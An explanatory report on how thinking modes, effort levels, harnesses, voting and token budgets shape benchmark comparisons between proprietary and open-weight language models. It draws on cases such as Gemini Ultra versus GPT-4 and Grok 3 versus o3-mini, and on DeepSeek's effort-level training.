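# Comparing Proprietary and Open-Weight AI Models Fairly: Thinking Modes, Agent Harnesses and Other Test Settings

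## What a score measures when one model can be run in many ways

Developers, researchers and governments compare AI models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for marking the answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, has 30 new problems a year. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bugs in real software for a model to fix. Each test yields a percentage for one model run in one particular way. Most leading models can now be run in many ways, so a table of these percentages is not simply a ranking of models.

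This report covers language models, which read and write text in tokens that can be whole words or parts of words. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it. Examples are DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Users can reach a proprietary (or closed) model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, only through its developer's products or programming interface.

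Many proprietary and open-weight models have a thinking mode, in which the model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer. For example, a model asked for 17 times 24 may reply "408" immediately with thinking off, but with thinking on it first writes that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) cautions that "reasoning" means only that the model outputs such a trace, whether or not it reasons as people do. The tokens in the trace are called thinking tokens. They make responses slower and more expensive, and proprietary developers often hide or summarise them. An effort level, such as low or high, is a request for less or more thinking that doesn't fix the number of tokens.

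For long tasks such as software repair, a model needs a harness (many sources say scaffold), which is software such as Claude Code or OpenHands that supplies the model's prompts and tools, handles its memory and controls when it stops. Choosing a harness is part of elicitation, which covers everything an evaluator does to get a model to perform as well as it can. The research group Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, and that some companies serving the model allow fewer. A score obtained through one of those companies would be lower than the model could reach, a problem called under-elicitation.

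Suppose a proprietary model scores 80% with thinking on and an open-weight model scores 70% with thinking off. The ten-point gap may come from the models or from the thinking setting, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which. The thinking setting is a confound, a difference in test conditions that could explain the difference in scores.

### The parts of a configuration

The way a model is run can change its score considerably. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave three scores for the reasoning model o1 on the 2024 AIME. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74%. When OpenAI drew 64 answers to each problem and took the most common, the score was 83%. When it ranked 1,000 answers per problem with a separate learned scoring function, the score was 93%, 19 points higher than with a single attempt.

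A reader also cannot correct for such a difference by subtracting a standard amount, because the benefit of voting depends on the test and the model. On GPQA Diamond, the 64-answer vote added less than a point to o1 (77.3% to 78.0%) but five points to o1-preview, an earlier version of the same model (73.3% to 78.3%).

So a score belongs to a whole configuration, which has at least these parts:

- the weights, meaning the exact version of the model
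- the thinking setting: on or off, and at which effort level
- the budget, or the limit on tokens, money, time or turns for each attempt
- the prompt, with the sampling settings that control how random the output is
- the harness and the tools in it
- the number of attempts, and the rule that turns several attempts into one result
- the provider, meaning the company or server that runs the model, and the interface through which the evaluator reaches it
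- the grader, which may be a program, a second model or a person

Some of these settings barely matter on some tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with so few questions. The harness can matter more. Epoch AI reports that switching it on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15%.

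Some faults in a test setup are hard to spot. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120b at all three of its reasoning effort levels through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, and got the same performance each time because the setting never reached the model. An evaluator who had tested only at "high" would have had no reason to suspect that the setting wasn't working.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, December 2023

Thinking began as a prompting technique. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked solutions before each question so that the model would write out its own steps too. With that change alone, Google's PaLM 540B reached the highest accuracy then known on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, ahead of a version of GPT-3 with extra training. A few months later, Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are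 Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer, which raised scores substantially on arithmetic and logic tests. An evaluator could now get quite different scores from the same weights by editing the prompt.

When Google launched Gemini Ultra, it highlighted a score of 90.0% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators had estimated for human experts. On its web page for the model, Google compared this with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and noted in a footnote that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques".

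GPT-4 and Gemini were tested in considerably different ways. OpenAI reported GPT-4's score using the usual "5-shot" method, in which the prompt contains five sample questions with answers. Gemini's score came from a method called CoT@32, which the Gemini Team at Google (2023) explained in *Gemini*. The evaluators sampled 32 chains of thought per question and used the shared answer if enough of the 32 agreed. Otherwise, they used the model's single most likely answer without any chain of thought. They had tuned the threshold for "enough" on a separate set of questions.

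To Google's credit, the technical report also contains both matched comparisons. Google ran GPT-4 with 32 chains itself, through OpenAI's interface, in November 2023.

| Method on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot for both | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4, by 2.7 points |
| CoT@32 for both | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra, by 2.75 points |
| Headline: CoT@32 against 5-shot | 90.0% | 86.4% | Gemini Ultra, by 3.6 points |

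The headline comparison overstated Gemini's lead, though only by about a point relative to the matched CoT@32 result. A bigger problem is that the two matched comparisons have different winners, because using 32 chains of thought raised Gemini Ultra's score by more than six points and GPT-4's by less than one. The LessWrong post *Gemini 1.0* identified this as the catch within days of the launch. The claim that Gemini Ultra beat human experts also depends on the method, since without the 32 chains it scored 83.7%, well below the experts' 89.8%.

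Which row deserves more weight depends partly on how the model will be used. The same post expressed a wish for a way to switch on the many-chain method in the product, which suggests that ordinary users could not. The 90% score came from a procedure that was not easily available to someone typing a question and reading one reply. It was still a good measure of what the model's weights could produce with some effort.

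### Grok 3 and o3-mini, February 2025

By 2025 developers were training models to reason. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs its own reasoning benchmark, described o1 as "let's think step by step" applied both in training and when answering. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights about four months after o1, and described how it had trained the model. Then, in January 2025, OpenAI offered o3-mini with a choice of low, medium and high effort. By OpenAI's account, o3-mini was comparable in mathematics to o1-mini at low effort and to o1 at medium, and it beat both at high, so one model now occupied three places in a ranking. Each level used more thinking tokens than the one below, but *Reasoning in High Gear*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many.

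xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced Grok 3 in February, a week after that year's AIME. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported 93.3% on the exam for Grok 3 in its thinking mode, at "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". Test-time compute is the computation a model spends on answering, as opposed to learning, and cons@64 is a consensus of 64 attempts, the same kind of vote that OpenAI had used for o1. The smaller Grok 3 mini got 90.8% by this method. The rival figure, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, was 86.6% for o3-mini at high effort.

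That 86.6% came from MathArena, a project that tests models on newly released mathematics contests, and it involved no vote. Each model answers every problem four times, and its score is the average over the four attempts (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *MathArena*). This average estimates how often a single attempt succeeds, a measure known as pass@1. xAI had also published pass@1 scores for its own models, 77.3% for Grok 3 and 82% for Grok 3 mini. On pass@1, the order is reversed, with o3-mini first and Grok 3 last.

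An OpenAI employee complained on X that a 64-attempt score had been paired with a single-attempt one. Geeky Gadgets reports that Boris Power of OpenAI accused xAI of manipulating the evaluation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that the company was copying OpenAI's own practice.

He was partly right, since OpenAI's charts for o1 did have shaded extensions for the 64-answer vote. But OpenAI gave both kinds of score for both models, so readers could compare like with like. On the 2024 AIME, the vote raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4% and o1's from 74.4% to 83.3%. Data Phoenix points out that where OpenAI did mix the methods, it gave the vote to the older o1, which still lost to a single attempt by o3-mini at high effort. That mismatch put OpenAI's new model at a disadvantage, so it didn't undermine the company's claim, whereas xAI's mismatch favored its own new model.

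The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Grok Grok* (2025), called the shaded part of the chart "not a fair comparison" but granted that, given the label, it was not a lie. Some of xAI's case did not depend on the vote. DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 3 Scales Up* reported that Grok 3 mini, in its usual thinking mode, beat o3-mini at high effort on the 2024 AIME, GPQA and the coding test LiveCodeBench. On the 2025 AIME, which model came out ahead depended on the method.

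Data Phoenix also records a broader objection from some participants in the argument, that no comparison of such scores is truly fair unless it accounts for the computing budget. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* had raised the same problem at the launch, because nobody outside the companies knew what each model's answers cost to produce. The objection applies to the pass@1 scores as much as to the votes. Even when Grok 3 and o3-mini each make a single attempt with thinking on, one may use several times as many tokens as the other.

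### Effort levels and the question they raise

The choice has since widened. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026 in three sizes, each with roughly five or six effort settings by Raschka's count. That makes at least fifteen possible entries in a results table, even if the prompt and harness stay the same. One setting, Ultra, also changes how the model runs as an agent. Raschka explains that it works at about the same effort as Max but splits the task among four subagents, which are extra copies of the model working in parallel.

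Labelling has improved. A launch table that xAI published in August 2026 included effort levels with model names, such as "Grok 4.6 High". Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* counted seven of the table's ten best scores as competitors'. However, according to the table's footnote, the competitors' scores were "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". Such scores can come from different harnesses, budgets and graders, which an effort label doesn't identify.

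Both of the old disputes involved two proprietary models. Settings can differ more when one model is open-weight, because several companies may serve the same weights, each with its own limits and faults. MathArena's results from late 2025 include such a comparison. Balunovic and colleagues excluded models without reasoning, ran the rest with the settings their developers recommended, and averaged accuracy over four contests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model, and Anthropic's proprietary Claude Sonnet 4.5 both have the tag "think" in the results table. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 88.3% at a cost of $0.22 per contest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.3% at $9.09.

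This comparison is about as careful as public ones get, because both models were given the same problems and graded the same way, and neither score relied on voting across several answers. The margins of error, about three points either way, are far too small to explain an eleven-point gap. But the "think" label doesn't show how many tokens each model used, whether either would have scored higher with a larger token allowance, or whether the recommended settings suited one better than the other. The cost figures don't answer these questions, because they combine the number of tokens with the price each seller charges.

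An evaluator could try to remove the doubt by giving both models the same settings, giving them the same budget, seeking the best result from each, or leaving each at its default. These rules can give different results, as the two matched rows for Gemini did. Is the comparison fair if thinking is on for both models?

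## Deciding which question the comparison should answer

Whether it is fair to switch thinking on for both models depends on what the comparison is meant to show. A company choosing a model for its help desk wants the best answers it can afford. A government institute that worries about misuse wants to know the most a model can do, even if finding out takes a lot of money and time. Both could run the same benchmark on the same two models, choose sensible settings and end up with different winners.

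Four matching rules can make two models' settings comparable: same settings, same budget, best effort and defaults. The choice of rule determines which question the comparison answers.

### What each matching rule measures

In a same-settings comparison, both models get the same prompt, thinking setting, token limit and harness. The gap between their scores estimates the effect of swapping one model for the other and changing nothing else. A company with a finished product often has to decide whether to make that swap, and researchers like the approach because other people can repeat the test. But the same setting can affect models differently. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a controlled study of prompting on multiple-choice questions, switching reasoning on added 12.74 percentage points to GPT-5.4's score and only 2.10 to Claude Sonnet 4's. The gap between the two models therefore changes by more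 than ten points depending on whether both are tested with reasoning on or off, even though the settings match in each test.

The same-budget rule sets a limit on tokens, money or time and lets the other settings differ. It estimates how much each model achieves with a given resource, which is useful to a buyer with a fixed amount to spend and to a researcher studying efficiency. But when the limit is tight, the test partly measures how briefly a model thinks. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) rescored answers that six models had produced with a limit of 256,000 tokens, as if they had stopped at various points between 1,000 and 32,000. Accuracy fell at markedly different rates, and models with concise reasoning tended to lose less. A tight limit can also make thinking look harmful. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B scored 87.0%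 on the school word problems of GSM8K with thinking off and a limit of 256 tokens. With thinking on, it scored lower even when it had twice as many tokens and some were reserved for the answer.

Under best effort, the evaluator looks for the prompt, thinking level, harness and budget at which each model does best. The result estimates capability, the top of each model's range. Safety evaluators need this estimate, as do policymakers who write rules about what models can do. The evaluator has to search separately for each model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), where models graded proofs, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning from its default to high quadrupled the cost and left its agreement with the reference verdicts at 84%. For the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, on a different sample, going from minimal to the highest effort raised agreement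 from 72% to 84%.

Best effort can mislead because the highest score an evaluator finds is only a lower limit on the highest score possible. Turning every setting up to its maximum isn't a reliable way to get the highest score either. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study of a guessing game between a questioner and an answerer, set out to run each model at its own maximum effort, on the grounds that matching token counts would force models into settings that aren't native to them. But Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens thinking on a single call and ran out of tokens before finishing its answer. The study ran it at medium effort instead, and it beat both of the other models, which ran at high.

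Testing each model at its default settings estimates what someone gets if they never change them. This suits the buyer of an off-the-shelf product, or a policymaker asking what the public is using. But defaults are product decisions that differ between developers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, notes that the strongest open models think by default, whereas GPT-5 sends each request to a fast model or a deeper reasoning model depending on the request's complexity. A comparison at defaults can therefore match a model that thinks on every request with one that thinks only on some. A developer can also change the default overnight without altering the weights.

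### One pair of models, five comparisons

Suppose a closed model A and an open-weight model B take the same test. The numbers in this example are invented. A's tokens cost $25 per million and B's cost $4. The prices per question below cover only thinking tokens.

| Thinking tokens per question | Score of A | Cost of A | Score of B | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | $0 | 55 | $0 |
| 20,000 | 80 (default) | $0.50 | 72 | $0.08 |
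| 60,000 | 82 | $1.50 | 84 (default) | $0.24 |

An evaluator could draw at least five comparisons from these six scores.

| Comparison | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off for both | 60 | 55 | A, by 5 |
| Each at its default | 80 | 84 | B, by 4 |
| 20,000 tokens each | 80 | 72 | A, by 8 |
| Best effort for each | 82 | 84 | B, by 2 |
| 50 cents a question | 80 | 84 | B, by 4 |

Fifty cents buys 20,000 tokens from A or 125,000 from B, which is more than double the 60,000 that B needs to score 84.

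Thinking is on for both models in four of the five comparisons. A wins one of those four and B wins three. An evaluator who wanted A to look better could also run A with 60,000 tokens and B with 20,000, report a ten-point lead, and truthfully add that thinking was on for both. Knowing only that thinking was on for both is therefore compatible with any result from a ten-point lead for A to a four-point lead for B.

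The default and 50-cent comparisons give the same scores only by coincidence. If B's price rose to $25 per million tokens, 50 cents would buy 20,000 tokens of either model and A would lead by eight points, but the default scores would stay the same. When both models get the same token budget, the result also depends on the size of that budget. A leads at 20,000 tokens each and B leads at 60,000, because the extra 40,000 tokens add two points to A's score and twelve to B's.

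All five comparisons are correct. A firm that needs instant replies and will run its model with thinking turned off should choose A, and one that can spend 50 cents on a question should choose B. A comparison deserves distrust if its publisher picked it after seeing all five.

### Is thinking part of the model or extra help?

Some people would accept only the comparison with thinking off, because they regard the others as tests of a model plus some assistance. Their argument goes like this:

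1. A model is its weights.
2. Thinking raises the score without changing the weights.
3. Whatever raises the score without changing the weights is help from outside the model.
4. So a comparison of models should switch thinking off.

Premise 1 is a sensible convention, but weights alone don't produce text. Given some text, they produce a score for every possible next token, and separate software has to pick a token, add it to the text and run the weights again. Every benchmark result depends on that software, even with thinking off. One option is to treat whatever stays the same in every test of a model as part of the model. Thinking that nobody can switch off would then belong to the model, while an optional thinking mode would be a test condition. This rule is awkward for an evaluator who has one model of each kind.

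Premise 2 is true at the time of testing but leaves out the training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train o1 to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. This changed the weights so that the model makes good use of thinking, and a test with thinking off doesn't measure that effect.

Premise 3 is the weakest, because the thinking tokens come from the same weights as the answer and, unlike a web search, bring in no outside facts. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives the example of a student who can't solve a maths problem mentally but succeeds at once with pen and paper. It also cites theoretical work showing that Transformers, the networks behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems if they have to answer immediately. A model that fails a problem can solve it with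 a longer chain of thought. Failure with few thinking tokens is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the ability.

This reply relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system knows or can compute, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied it to tests of people against image-recognition software, borrowing from research on infants and animals. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they know something about gravity and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

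Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if the result doesn't depend on such constraints. Sometimes that means imposing the same constraint on both sides, and sometimes it means giving each side different conditions. Researchers who study how creatures learn from rewards use water for rodents, stickers for children and money for adults, because each group needs a reward it values. In the invented example, allowing each model 20,000 tokens imposes the same constraint on both, while the best-effort test gives each model the conditions that suit it.

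A difference can remain even when the test conditions are fair. Researchers once taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, in case only his vocal tract was keeping him from learning English, and he still failed to pick up syntax. That failure is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their inability to speak. A review of animal research, *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, concludes that when one species outperforms another, the reason is often the context of the test, though it accepts that differences of degree remain.

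Unequal test conditions have also produced a false gap between people and language models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had received none of these. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

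All this supports letting models think, but it doesn't show that thinking merely uncovers an ability that was already complete. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the people at the two ends of the line. Across lists of 4 to 1,024 names, GPT-5.4 was right 77.1% of the time without reasoning and 99.9% of the time at high effort. In a separate test with 2,048 names, it scored 94.0% at high effort on the original wording but 65.0% on an equivalent version with some statements reversed ("Bob is behind Amy"). Thinking greatly extended the range in which the model succeeded, but the model still didn't apply the rule reliably.

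*ReasonLab* tentatively suggests that thinking helps GPT-5.4 six times as much as Claude Sonnet 4 because some models already do part of the work internally when they answer directly. If so, comparing models only in their thinking modes would favour those with more visible reasoning, even though they may not reason better.

Researchers also disagree about whether separating competence from performance in an AI model is useful, as *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) notes. The paper suggests looking for competence in the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text, and for performance in its replies to prompts. That would be hard to do with a closed model whose developer doesn't reveal the probabilities.

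On balance, thinking is the model's own work, and a comparison of what models can do should allow it. How much to allow is a separate choice, and psychologists face a similar one when they test people. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, explain that intelligence tests are meant to measure maximal performance, the most people can do when they try their hardest. Personality measures are meant to capture typical performance, what people usually do. Someone with a doctorate in engineering can solve very hard mathematical problems but may not bother when nothing depends on it. Psychologists therefore set conditions for calling a test maximal. *Understanding and Assessing Cultural Intelligence* lists three: people know that someone is evaluating them, accept that they should do their best, and take a test short enough for them to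 stay focused.

Testing a model at its best effort is like measuring a person's maximal performance, and testing it at default settings is like measuring typical performance. The parallel is loose, because an evaluator can set a model's effort directly but has to guess how hard a person is trying. Kyllonen and Kell cite a correlation of 0.42 between typical and maximal performance at work, so either one accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. If models are anything like people in this respect, a ranking at full effort could be a poor guide to everyday use. Comparing one model's maximal performance with another's typical performance is even worse, and Google's headline comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 came close to doing that.

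### Does best effort reward the bigger team?

A practical objection to best effort is that a model may win simply because it has more engineers behind it. A large company can spend weeks tuning the prompts for its own model, while a volunteer testing an open-weight rival may have only an afternoon.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how far prompt choice can move a ranking. They tested six small open-weight embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings, with about 40 reasonable prompts for each of 11 tasks. When the model bge-large got its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When one model got its best prompts and the others got their worst, any of the six could come first. A developer could cause the first kind of distortion without meaning to cheat, by reporting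 results from the prompt that worked best during development.

These results are a good argument against uneven effort but a weaker one for identical or default settings, because some models in the same study scored well below what they would have with other reasonable prompts when they were given the default ones.

A single fixed prompt can also favour one side. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran four proprietary and two open-weight models on seven benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation suite. They started with HELM's standard prompt and then tried four alternatives, two of which searched automatically for better instructions or examples. With the best prompting method for each model, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The average gains were uneven:

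| Model | Standard prompt | Best prompting method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (proprietary) | 70.9% | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (proprietary) | 64.8% | 69.8% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o (proprietary) | 61.0% | 65.9% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (proprietary) | 61.4% | 66.2% | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 57.2% | 64.2% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B (open-weight) | 47.8% | 60.4% | 12.6 |

The standard prompt lowered the scores of the two open-weight models the most, perhaps because they were the weakest of the six. On a test of medical calculations, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points with the standard prompt, but the lead vanished when each model had its best prompt.

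Nearly all of the average improvement came from asking the models to reason step by step, and o3-mini was the only one of the six that had been running as a reasoning model from the start. In effect, the test with an identical prompt had compared o3-mini with thinking on to its rivals with thinking off.

The same experiment suggests an answer to the objection about engineers. Aali and colleagues equalised effort but let the settings differ, giving every model the same search procedure and number of trials and tuning the prompts on questions separate from the test. Once the models were reasoning step by step, the automatic searches raised the average only from 66.2% to 66.3%. A big team would therefore have had little to gain from further tuning on these question-and-answer tests. Agent tasks leave more room for gains from tuning, but Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model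 risks tuning to the test. It considers a standard harness usually enough for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code better for finding out what the frontier can do.

Best effort also needs a rule for what counts as effort, because almost any model will correctly answer 17 times 24 if the prompt first says "the answer is 408". Philosophers have often analysed ability as what people would succeed at if they tried. By the same analysis, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds and the best explanation of its output is that it was attempting the task.

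The words "some set of conditions" justify a separate search for each model, since a prompt that works poorly for one may suit another. The proviso rules out prompts that supply the answer. To check for this, an evaluator can change 24 to 25 in the question. A model that multiplies will now answer 425, while one that copies from the prompt will still answer 408. Rewording the question without changing the numbers should not change the answer. The same kind of check can expose a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers.

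### Why risk assessment of open weights looks to the ceiling

A proprietary model may have a dangerous ability that its users can't reach because the developer has added a filter or limited how long the model can think. The developer can also tighten those controls later or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, users control nearly all the conditions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes open-weight releases as irreversible, which makes what the developer does before release more important.

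Users can also keep improving their elicitation after the release by finding a better prompt, building a better harness, allowing more thinking or training the model further. This has happened with harmless tasks such as arithmetic, where tests run just before the discovery of the prompt "Let's think step by step" would have underestimated what models could do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore recommends testing for what a motivated bad actor could plausibly get out of a model, because a technique discovered later may otherwise show that the developer released the model without sufficient safeguards.

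For open weights, this means assessing versions of the model that don't exist yet. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to consider the full range of modified models others might make from the one they release. It points out that standard tests, which look only at a model's replies to given inputs, give only a lower bound on the worst case.

OpenAI assessed gpt-oss this way, training it further for harmful uses to see how capable it could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the model improved, especially in biology, but on average stayed below the company's proprietary o3. It concluded that the release might add some biological risk without significantly advancing the frontier. A test of gpt-oss at its default settings could not have supported that conclusion, even if those settings had been carefully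 matched to o3's.

In the invented example, a risk assessor would give little weight to A's eight-point lead at 20,000 tokens each, because anyone who downloads B can exceed that limit. The assessor also wouldn't treat 84 as the highest score B can reach. B gained twelve points between 20,000 and 60,000 tokens and may gain more beyond that, and 50 cents would pay for 125,000 tokens.

It is hard to say where such a search should stop. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that further improvement will always be possible. The cautious choice would be to put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the paper considers this probably excessive and does not say how much effort is appropriate. A claim that an open-weight model is safe to release therefore depends on an estimate of how much skill, time and money its most dangerous users will have.

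## Setting the thinking mode and effort level

After choosing a matching rule, an evaluator has to turn it into settings, which vary by developer. Four kinds of control are common.

| Control | What the evaluator chooses | A model that has it |
|---|---|---|
| On/off switch | Whether the model thinks before it answers | Qwen3, from Alibaba |
| Token budget | The most thinking tokens the model may use | Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic |
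| Effort level | A word such as low, high or max | GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI |
| Adaptive thinking | At most an effort level, because the model settles on each request whether to think at all | Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic |

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that turning thinking off in Qwen3 only adds an empty reasoning block to the prompt, so the same weights produce an answer without reasoning first. When Qwen3 reaches its token budget, software interrupts the reasoning and the model has to answer with what it has so far.

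Developers also replace these controls without much warning. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* reports two such changes during its experiments. Google's Gemini 3 models moved from a token budget to named levels, and a request that sends only a token budget runs at the default level with no error message. Claude Opus 5 ignores token budgets. An older test script can therefore run to the end at a level the tester did not choose.

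### How DeepSeek trains effort

Effort levels work because developers train models to respond to them. DeepSeek (2026) described its method for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model it began serving publicly in September 2026. During reinforcement learning, a line in the model's instructions gives an effort value from 1 to 100. The model writes several answers to each problem at each of a few effort values. The reward for each answer is based on its quality, minus a penalty for the length of the thinking.

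The deduction is k(b) × ℓ / L, up to a fixed maximum. Here ℓ is the number of thinking tokens and L is a reference length. The factor k(b) falls as effort rises:

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

- b is the effort value in the instructions, and b_min is the lowest value in training.
- k(b) is the deduction for every L thinking tokens at that effort.
- k₀ is the deduction at b_min, so it sets the overall pressure to be brief.
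- τ (tau) controls how fast the deduction shrinks. Raising b by τ divides it by e, which is about 2.72.

In an invented example, b_min is 25, τ is 25, k₀ is 0.2 and L is 10,000 tokens. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the reward Raschka describes for maths and code. At effort 50, the exponent is −(50 − 25)/25 = −1, so k(50) is 0.2 × 0.368, or about 0.074.

| Effort value | Deduction for 10,000 thinking tokens |
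|---|---|
| 25 | 0.200 |
| 50 | 0.074 |
| 75 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.010 |

If another 10,000 tokens would raise the chance of solving a problem from 60% to 65%, they would add 0.05 to the average reward. The penalty for those tokens is more than 0.05 at effort 25 or 50, so training discourages them, but less than 0.05 at 75 or 100, where training encourages them. DeepSeek compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem at the same effort.

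DeepSeek also gives a reason for the exponential. If the benefit of further thinking declines exponentially, equal steps in effort should add roughly equal numbers of tokens. DeepSeek offers this only as an approximation, and the number of tokens per step still varies by problem. In its tests at effort 100, responses averaged 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026 and more than seven times as many, 86,100, on MathArena Apex, a set of much harder contest problems.

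DeepSeek's own service replaces the numeric scale with three settings, low (50), high (75) and max (100), so "low" is the midpoint of the scale. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights can write other values, such as 25 or 60, into the instructions. DeepSeek found that values between the trained ones give results in between.

### One developer's max and another's

DeepSeek's "max" is the highest level on its effort scale, but DeepSeek chose the scale's length penalty, and a larger k₀ would have made "max" mean less thinking. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists the different methods other developers use to set their levels. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort words in its instructions, while Moonshot AI penalised its open-weight Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget that varied by problem. These methods do not ensure that one company's "high" is equal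 to another's.

The amount of thinking can differ greatly between models. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of how models settle what context-dependent words such as "here" refer to, counted thinking tokens at each effort level. Claude Opus 4.6's highest average was 1,076 tokens per trial, at max, while GPT-5.2's was 7,611, at xhigh, about seven times as many. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, averaged 2,613 at high. The study covered only one kind of task, and Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to write the test materials, which might have made them easy for it. Even so, the differences are large enough that top settings shouldn't be treated as equal amounts of thinking.

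Effort level names don't mean the same thing on every model. On Claude Opus 5, xhigh is one step below max, but on some other models it is the highest level. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on the kind of data work large companies do, found that several developers quietly run one level as another, so some levels differ only in name.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
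| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | runs as high |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | runs as high |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.6 | runs as high | 20.5 | 25.4 |

An evaluator who asked for medium effort on every model would have run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at high. The choice of label also changes which model scores higher. Qwen 3.8 Max leads GPT-6 Sol by 1.6 points at low and trails by 6.3 at high. When each runs at its own best level, which for Qwen is medium, the gap is 10.5 points. Qwen's context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) is comparatively short, so longer reasoning fills it sooner, and only Qwen's runs ran out of room in the study.

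A comparison of "max" with "max", or of "max" with "xhigh", therefore satisfies neither the same-settings rule nor the same-budget rule. It can still be a fair best-effort comparison if each model scores highest at the top of its range, which the evaluator has to check by running the lower levels too.

### What more effort buys

DeepSeek ran such a check on its DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model at effort values from 25 to 100. Output grew by a factor of about 2.5.

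| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% | 9.2 |
| MathArena Apex (contest mathematics) | 25.3% | 65.6% | 40.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.6% | 90.9% | 1.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 66.0% | 74.2% | 8.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% | 8.2 |

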